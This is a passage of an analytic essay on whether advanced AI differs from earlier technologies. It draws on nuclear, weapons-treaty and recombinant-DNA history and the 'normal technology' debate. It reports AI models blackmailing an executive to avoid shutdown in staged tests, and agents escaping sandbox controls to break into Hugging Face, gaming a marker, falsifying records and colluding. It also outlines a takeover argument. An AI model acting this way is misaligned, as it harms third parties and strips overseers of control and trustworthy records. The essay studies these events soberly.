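One reader of his essay gave masks as an example. Early in 2020 American officials discouraged the public from wearing them, partly to save supplies for hospitals, and on 3 April they reversed their advice. The reader thought officials should have said from the start that masks were scarce and that medical workers needed them most. That message is barely more complicated than "masks don't work," and it would not have needed a reversal. The reader believed the public could have handled more than one dial, but leaders on both sides assumed it couldn't and simplified their messages so much that the messages were wrong.

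### What happened when governments restricted one technology

If the dial view is right, past attempts to restrict one technology should have led to attempts to restrict others. The table lists some of the best-known attempts.

| Target | Main restriction | Outcome | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activities during Covid | Closures and distancing from March 2020 | Most rules ended by 2022, some long after the evidence had changed | Often between activities; medical rules loosened at the same time |
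| Nuclear power in the United States | New regulator in 1975; stricter rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island | No reactor from a new order started up until 2023 | To nearly all types of reactor, but not to industry in general |
| Biological weapons | Convention in force from 1975 | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Hardly at all |
| Chemical weapons | Convention in force from 1997 | States had destroyed all declared stockpiles by July 2023; Syria used such weapons after joining | Light inspection of civilian factories |
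| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force from 1970 | Nine countries have them; warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 | To the reprocessing of reactor fuel |
| Recombinant DNA | Asilomar conference in February 1975; American guidelines in 1976 | Regulators relaxed the guidelines from 1979 | Briefly, in a few places |

American nuclear power looks like the strongest example of a single dial of progress. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing reactors from an agency that had also promoted them. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, including all those ordered from 1974 to 1978. The first reactor ordered after 1978 to start up was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, in 2023. It and its twin cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

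Regulation was one of several causes. Growth in electricity demand fell by more than half after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Construction costs were already rising before Three Mile Island, but the new rules added to them, particularly when the regulator required changes to half-built plants. Engineers with smaller or safer designs had to satisfy the same regulator, under rules written for large conventional reactors.

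The restrictions spread widely within the nuclear industry and obstructed a technology that could have replaced a great deal of coal, but they did not spread to the economy as a whole. While reactor orders were drying up, Congress deregulated airlines (1978) and then railways and road haulage (1980), and people began selling personal computers without needing anyone's permission. Americans burned about twice as much coal in 2007 as in 1975. Restricting nuclear power helped to increase coal use, which was bad for public health, whereas a single dial would have turned both down.

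Other building projects did become harder to approve, partly because of a law that also applied to reactors. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1971 a court ordered nuclear regulators to apply it fully, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Opponents have since used the same law against highways, pipelines and wind farms. So step 1 is partly true of construction in America. But the law was in force before most of the fight over reactors, so it is poor evidence that fear of one technology restricts the rest.

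Weapons treaties can ban a dangerous use of a technology while allowing other uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans or permits toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A company may produce phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, for making plastics, but nobody may use it as a weapon. Makers of the riskier chemicals must declare them and allow inspections. American chemical companies supported the treaty, and the world's capacity to produce chemicals roughly doubled between 2000 and 2017.

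The Biological Weapons Convention draws a similar line but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies. The ban has stayed narrow, but this has made it much less effective. Stricter inspection would have intruded further on ordinary biology.

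These bans were also easier to keep narrow because few civilians wanted nerve gas or weaponised anthrax. People want advanced AI for almost everything, so nuclear technology is a closer comparison. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons, for the time being, and promised the others access to peaceful nuclear energy. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today. A later treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no country that has them has joined.

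In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries tightened their controls, and in 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but American companies did not resume reprocessing. In this case a restriction did spread from a weapon to a peaceful industry, because both use the same material. France kept reprocessing and got most of its electricity from reactors.

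The hardest case for the dial view is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the risks. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

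The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The alarm did spread at first. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced several bills, none of which passed. As experiments showed no sign of the feared dangers, the agency relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and again in the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

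Scientists had publicly warned that their own work might be dangerous, and within a decade their field was a thriving industry. They had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on the same source of money, and the conference organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Genetic engineering later ran into trouble over food. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, although Europeans with diabetes were injecting genetically engineered insulin every day.

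Covid produced evidence on both sides. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen's main complaint is that rules stayed the same after scientists learned that the virus travels through the air. He goes much too far when he calls masks useless, since a well-fitted respirator filters airborne particles. But he has a point about how long rules last, because American health officials recommended keeping six feet apart until August 2022. Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that party politics and the strength of teachers' unions explained much better than local infection rates which American school districts reopened in the autumn of 2020. This is roughly what someone who believed in a Covid dial would expect.

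Other governments separated the questions. Denmark reopened nurseries and primary schools in April 2020, about a month before restaurants. Sweden, which had a reputation for doing nothing, kept schools open for younger children but banned large gatherings and visits to care homes. Even in the United States, rules on medicine loosened while rules on daily life tightened. Regulators authorised a vaccine only eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and made it much easier for doctors to treat patients by video. At least 26 states later reacted to the restrictions by limiting the powers of their health officials.

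### Do opinions about technologies move together?

Surveys find that public attitudes vary widely from one technology to another. If people had a single attitude to progress, someone who disliked nuclear power would usually dislike gene editing and computers too. In the European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 87% of people expected solar energy to improve life over the next twenty years, compared with 77% for computers and information technology, 53% for biotechnology and genetic engineering, and 39% for nuclear energy.

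People even distinguish between uses of the same physics. The psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which members of the American League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. They ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Slovic found that ordinary people react strongly to dangers that are dreadful and unfamiliar, so they do distinguish between technologies, though not always well.

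Different people also object to different things, so the objections don't seem to come from one group that opposes progress in general. Bastiaan Rutjens, Robbie Sutton and Romy van der Lee studied Americans' doubts about science in 2018. Political conservatism best predicted doubts about climate change, and religiosity best predicted doubts about vaccines. Neither had much to do with attitudes to genetically modified food, which people who knew less about science tended to doubt more.

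However, opinions can start to move together once a technology becomes a political symbol. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, which most of them had barely heard of. Among those given no further information, cultural outlook made little difference. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, people who valued individual freedom and hierarchy saw it more favourably, and people with egalitarian and communal values saw it less favourably. This suggests that a technology can acquire a political identity as people learn about it.

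Many people also seem able to support a technology while wanting caution, the combination described in step 4 as too subtle. In a 2018 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Agreeing with this in a survey is easy, and politicians may still find simpler slogans more useful. But the survey gives little reason to think that voters can't hold both views.

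### When restrictions spread

The evidence doesn't support a single dial of progress for a whole society. Restrictions on one technology do spread to others, but mostly through specific links, most commonly a shared law, regulator or material. Efforts to prevent nuclear proliferation held back reprocessing because plutonium can be used in a reactor or a bomb, and new reactor designs had to go through a licensing system built for old ones. Airlines and computers had no such link to reactors, and the restrictions didn't spread to them.

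A restriction is more likely to stay narrow if it covers a particular use or a short list of dangerous activities, and if powerful people whose activities are not on the list have a reason to keep it from expanding. The chemical industry helped keep the chemical weapons treaty narrow in this way. A law that lets any objector demand a review of any major project has no comparable limit. How long a restriction lasts also depends partly on who can change it. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health could relax their guidelines within three years, whereas California's 1976 law against new nuclear plants is still in force fifty years later.

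Partisan identity can link measures somewhat as a shared law does, because people then support or oppose them as a set. In the United States, Covid measures came closest to this. With AI, the danger of affecting other technologies is probably greatest where opponents use general powers to stop it. For example, people who fight data centres through planning rules may strengthen rules that also delay houses and power lines.

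Cowen was therefore right to ask how the political process would change a proposal, and Mowshowitz is right that the dial partly exists. But someone who wants a narrow rule for AI can influence most of these conditions by choosing which powers to use, defining the target precisely and making the rule easy to revise. If they kept quiet, those choices would be left to people who care less about keeping the rule narrow.

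## Is advanced AI different in kind from earlier technologies?

Even if legislators can keep a rule for AI narrow, they have little reason to write one unless advanced AI differs from the technologies that general law already handles. Every invention is new in some way, so the differences that matter are those that would weaken whatever made earlier technologies turn out well. Much of that success came from people noticing what a product did and then improving it or giving it up. Americans took about fifty years to do this with leaded petrol, but the petrol could not act to stop them, as an advanced AI might.

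### Two accounts of AI

In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism," Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that people who favor technology should be uniquely careful with AI. The essay opens with a picture, based on an internet meme, that contrasts three views of technology. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and ruin ahead. Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, see danger behind and paradise ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several roads ahead, some good and some bad.

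Buterin spends most of the essay praising technology, and he thinks delaying an invention usually does a lot of harm. He makes an exception for AI because he sees it as more like a new species that could soon overtake us in intelligence than like the printing press or the aeroplane. This is close to what Elmore means by "alien mind." He also thinks AI could kill everyone, which other technologies probably couldn't. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and rebuild, but a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He still doesn't want to stop AI research altogether, and he puts much of his hope in defensive technologies.

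Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and they mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training produces a vast set of numbers that nobody can read in the way a programmer reads code.
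2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it behave as if it wants things, because persistence and getting round obstacles help with almost any task.
3. The system's aims may differ from what its developers rewarded. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
4. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system far more capable than people would pursue its aims at their expense.
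5. People would not get a second attempt, because the first serious failure would kill everyone who could learn from it.

The sweetener example shows that step 3 is possible. But evolution had no plan, whereas developers can test a system and retrain it. They also train it on human writing, which may give it many human values. The book makes a stronger case that an AI system's aims would differ somewhat from ours than that the difference would have to be fatal.

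Some people who build AI also talk about it as if it were alive. Jack Clark, a technology journalist before he co-founded Anthropic, calls AI systems "strange creatures" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) and says he came to this view reluctantly. He thinks many people would prefer to learn that the creature is only a pile of clothes on a chair. But the metaphor assumes that AI is different in kind, which is the point in dispute, and a company that sells AI has little to lose if its products sound powerful.

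The fullest opposing account is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard. Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform society over decades. They see AI as a tool, not a separate species. They think people can and should keep it under control, and that this won't require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

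Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI system from any effect on society. For example, somebody has to turn the system into a product, and then companies have to buy it and change how they work. In their view, benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to shape the result.

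Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a very weak claim, and many people who fear AI could accept it for the systems of a few years ago. They also deny that "normal" means predictable. AI companions surprised most observers, while a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. He was remarkably accurate about what the technology would be able to do but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

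The original essay describes what the two men regard as the median outcome, and they don't put probabilities on the alternatives. Buterin could accept their forecast and still want an exception for AI because of the chance of a much worse outcome.

Critics have mostly attacked the essay's forecast. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems even if the systems have the wrong aims. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish its author admits to sharing. Even if that explains the essay's popularity, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

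In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* responded to a writer who takes a middle position. He agrees that AI has so far affected the economy much as a normal technology would, but thinks it is fundamentally different because it gains abilities that nobody planned and could quickly become dangerous in many new fields. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can become more resilient without extraordinary measures. Since AI could be ordinary in one respect and exceptional in another, it helps to consider the possible differences one at a time.

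### Does AI act on aims of its own?

An AI system has an aim, in the sense used here, if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some result and finds another way when something blocks it. This does not require feelings. A chess program has an aim in this sense, but it can only move pieces. An AI agent can run programs and send messages, so it has far more ways to get around an obstacle.

In 2025 most of the evidence came from staged tests. Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs. Critics replied that the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

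In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got round these controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

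OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

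Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up on an exercise, and many looked for ways to cheat.

The August investigation found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how an automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise, but they believed that the marker would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the marker made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The initial explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had broken in to steal the answers.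 Fortune suggested that the models might not even have considered this cheating.

### What the break-in shows about intent

A student who breaks into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked doesn't want to harm the school, but does intend to break in and knows it is forbidden. The agents seem to have been in a similar position. In the reasoning it wrote out while working, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents realised the activity was unethical and outside their task. These agents joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

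This was misalignment in the ordinary sense. The agents had instructions to exploit one particular weakness in each program and a warning that other approaches would fail. But their aim came from the test, and neither report describes agents that wanted freedom or meant to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

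The agents' aims also shifted as they worked. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own exercise and began collecting access and information that might help the group. Others risked failing their own exercise to run an experiment for everyone else. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

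Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain false entries. The false entries that the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to fool the automatic marker. That makes their intentions look less sinister, but a person who relied on a falsified record would still be misled.

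Some agents refused to take part. One noted that the others were doing something "clearly unethical" and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

The investigation doesn't show what these models would do in other circumstances. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse given a reason. The investigators could not question the main model. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

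Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this an accident with familiar causes. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards that protect its customers. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also found that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The outside investigators did not check these findings.

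The incident is harder to reconcile with the claim that harm comes from deploying AI, not from developing it, because the main model was an internal research model. One could reply that running thousands of agents on networked computers already counts as deployment. In that case, the controls Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would have to start inside the laboratory, before there is a product to regulate.

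Models from other companies have behaved in similar ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent incidents, involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Since the incidents involved two companies' models, something peculiar to OpenAI's training is unlikely to fully explain the behavior.

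These events support the early steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument much better than the later ones. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. This is close to what steps 2 and 3 predict. But the agents misunderstood their own test, got in each other's way and left a huge amount of evidence, so they were far from the unbeatable opponent described in step 4.

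### How fast is AI spreading?

A technology that spreads quickly leaves people less time to notice its problems. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people alive. Electricity spread much more slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and only about half of American homes had electricity by 1925.

But people can start using a chatbot with the phones and internet connections they already have. Threads, a social network owned by Meta, signed up 100 million people in five days in July 2023, and few people would say this made it a new kind of technology.

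Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of firms now say they use it, up from 18% eight months earlier. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. The survey counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 3,000, and it may count a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that depends on it. The figure for ChatGPT has a similar problem, since it includes people who use it only once a week.

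Working time would be a more informative measure. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now old, and few people then used agents that work for hours on their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of gap. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares that slow process to the electrification of factories. At first, factory owners often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged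 the building around the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1900 and about half in 1920.

In Persuasion's podcast episode *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the host, Yascha Mounk, recalled someone in Silicon Valley pointing to an empty field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. Mounk found Narayanan's scepticism about such forecasts persuasive, but objected that something on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. Part of the disagreement is about what "abnormal" means. Electricity changed nearly everything, but countries managed it through ordinary institutions, which wrote some rules specifically for power companies.

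Slow adoption is good evidence about AI's effects on jobs and economic growth, but it's much less reassuring about catastrophes, because one careless or malicious user may be enough to cause one. What happened to Hugging Face didn't depend on whether 22% or 80% of firms had adopted AI.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

Some people fear a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do some of the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems do more of it. Progress could then become too fast for companies or governments to respond, and society could lose the time it has always had to adjust to new technologies.

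In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI with a better model of chemistry, for example, would still have to wait for experiments. But Narayanan was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a July lecture to machine-learning researchers. He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. This is a large concession, since his critics expect this sort of discontinuity.

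The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who was leading. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

The two findings are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose AI does a share *f* of a research project instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, the project then goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. If *f* is 26%, that is about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half of the work, and a tenfold gain would require 90%. The real gain is probably smaller than the formula gives, because Claude's share takes time and people have to check it.

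Under this formula, both sides can also find support in the same data. Progress hardly speeds up while AI is taking over the first quarter of the work, then speeds up sharply near the end, so the absence of a doubling so far is weak evidence that there won't be one later. But some of the remaining work may be very hard to hand over, or may be waiting for large training runs to finish, in which case AI's share of the work would stop well short of 90%.

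Outside evidence suggests that the hard part is considerable. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research," an August 2026 essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, rests on two case studies in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the "yet" in the title is a reminder that the limitation may be temporary. Still, the cases suggest that AI can lead a growing share of research tasks without being able to take over a researcher's judgement about what is worth finding out.

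### Will AI replace human work in general?

Earlier machines replaced people at particular jobs, and those people found other work that machines couldn't do, though sometimes only after years of hardship. A machine that could do everything would leave them no other work to find. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can reach that point. On this view, whether AI has aims of its own may be important, but having them wouldn't make AI unique.

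theahura has heard no explanation of why AI should be unable to learn any given human task. A company can pay people to record themselves doing it and then train a model on the recordings. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that some office job is permanently safe. It works less well for tasks that depend on knowing a particular customer or that come up once in a career, because there is little to record.

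The blogger also claims, mistakenly, that it is almost true by definition that no jobs will remain if AI can do everything better than people. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of typing would leave her one less hour for surgery. People could likewise keep working alongside superior AI as long as AI was scarce. But this doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If a company can rent enough computing power to do a day's work for one dollar, it has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

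People may also want a human to do some jobs, such as coaching their children or judging a criminal case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a larger change, with people spending more and more of their work controlling AI. In his lecture, Narayanan predicted that jobs will be radically different, but said that no laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The evidence so far shows AI replacing some workers, but not workers in general. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This could be an early sign of wider losses, or AI could be doing the work of beginners while making experienced workers more valuable. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that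 AI hasn't replaced software engineers and argued that it won't, but the second claim is a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

If AI did replace human workers generally, people could lose political influence as well as income. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that nineteenth-century workers won a share of industry's gains through unions and votes. Workers could do this partly because employers and governments needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions might stop serving people once they no longer depended on human work, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. Solving misalignment therefore wouldn't remove this danger.

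### Can people undo their mistakes?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI safety is unusually hard because developers can't recover from failing the first real test. They compare it with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it has left. Weaker AI systems will fail first, and developers can learn from those failures. But a method that restrains a system too weak to escape may not restrain a stronger one, which would have reason to behave well until it could win.

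Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch most mistakes in time to correct them, because companies adopt new systems gradually and try them on unimportant tasks first. They also put more trust in resilience, the ability to limit and repair damage, than in predicting every danger. This approach is sensible for visible faults but less helpful with a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. The agents in July were already spending a great deal of effort working out how their test was marked.

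The July incident gives some support to each side. People undid most of the damage. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI isolated the model and put new controls on its research. People also took weeks to notice the problem, compared with decades for asbestos.

However, those weeks were a long time given how fast the agents worked. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of the message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. They closed one route and unknowingly wiped the message board. By 8 July agents had built another. The attack on Hugging Face was largely over by the 13th, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on the 20th. It is unusual in the history of technology for a quick repair to fail within days because the faulty product found a way round it.

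Some decisions about AI are hard to reverse even if no AI system resists. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and the company can't take them back. Dependence also makes a technology hard to give up. If a government learned today that electricity had been a mistake, it couldn't switch off the supply, because hospitals and water pumps would stop. A country that had handed much of its work to AI would face the same difficulty.

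### Which of these differences are new?

Electricity is a good precedent for AI's economic effects. It was useful for almost everything, needed decades of reorganisation and made people depend on it. AI is moving faster than electricity did, but speed alone wouldn't make it different in kind. Tools have also helped make better tools for centuries. Factories build machine tools with other machine tools, and engineers have long designed computer chips on computers. In each case people still did the thinking that led to the next design. If AI took over that thinking too, these precedents would no longer help much, but Anthropic's figures indicate that this hasn't happened at the company.

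Earlier technologies also carried irreversible dangers. Nobody has been able to erase the knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb. During the Second World War, American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a future AI system, because there is no established theory of what training will produce.

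Pathogens resemble AI in more ways. They copy themselves, may be impossible to recall, and can gain abilities that nobody planned. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus in the hope of making mice infertile. The altered virus instead killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it does so by blind variation and can't read a description of the drug and plan around it.

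Computer worms come closer in one respect. In 1988 a worm written by a student, Robert Morris, did more damage than he intended, disabling several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. But the worm used only the methods Morris had given it, so engineers could stop it once they understood those methods. The agents in July found new methods on their own and passed them to one another.

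The nearest precedent for the general replacement of labour is what happened to horses and mules. Their number in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million in 1960, because engines did nearly all the work they had been kept for. The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses in the 1980s. People might do much better than horses did, because they can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines. But no technology, including current AI, has replaced humans in nearly all their work.

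The remaining difference from earlier technologies is that AI agents can already pursue aims nobody gave them and invent new ways around safeguards. They have done this only clumsily so far, and with many of the usual protections switched off. But we can learn almost nothing from the history of electricity about how to contain such a system, and nuclear weapons and pathogens are only partial guides because they can't study the people guarding them. Electricity is a reasonable starting point for forecasting AI's effect on productivity, but the good record of past technologies is very weak evidence that people will keep control of much more capable agents.

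## How large a risk would justify slowing one technology?

Anyone who doubts that people will keep control of advanced AI still has to decide how much risk its benefits are worth. Hazell and Barnett came close to discussing this below Elmore's essay, but they ended up debating whether to call AI an "exception." Hazell argued that even a 10% chance of catastrophe could be far too high, because the stakes are enormous and it would be harder to change course than with most technologies. Barnett agreed that the risk was too high but still wouldn't call AI an exception, because in the most probable scenario it "may well be the best technology ever."

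Barnett was talking about the most likely outcome, while Hazell was talking about whether the risk is worth taking. A drug that cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth will probably help any given patient, but no doctor would prescribe it for a headache. Even a 1% risk can be too high if the possible harm is severe enough.

With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of success, the gamble is a bad one if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as success is good. Hazell and Barnett never discussed that ratio, but several economists have tried to work out something like it.

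### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by Charles Jones of Stanford (not the Jones who estimated the returns to research with Summers), presents a simple model of the choice. A society can switch on an AI that, each year it runs, raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* but has a chance δ of killing everyone. If people switch it off before that happens, they keep their higher consumption permanently. The society only has to choose how many years to run it.

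To compare consumption with lives, Jones needs the value of a year of life, *v*. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that *v* is about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6 years of consumption.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if *g* exceeds δ × *v*. Suppose *g* is 10%, δ is 1% and *v* is 6. The gain is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.01 × 6, or 0.06, so the society should switch the AI on. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, which raises *v*, and the society should stop running the AI when *v* reaches 10.

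How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Jones first assumes log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. *v* then rises by only 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to get from 6 to 10. The general formula for the best running time, 1/δ − *v*/*g* with *v* at its starting value, also gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold in that time, and the chance that the AI has killed everyone by the end is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%.

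If δ is 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so the society should never switch the AI on. The answer changes when δ is *g*/*v*, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says that his values for δ are "completely made up," and nobody can measure the real value nearly well enough to tell 1% from 2%. Yet under log utility, that difference determines whether the society should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction or never use the AI at all.

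The answer changes again if the benefit of extra consumption falls faster. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the doubling before, so well-being, which is 6 today on Jones's scale, could never exceed 7. The society should then stop after about 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the value of a life-year reaches 10. The total risk of extinction over that time is about 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, the society should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

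Jones finds the cautious versions more plausible. Under log utility, people should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption, an implication he considers unappealing. But the cautious versions also assume we know how much better life would be at a level of wealth nobody has experienced.

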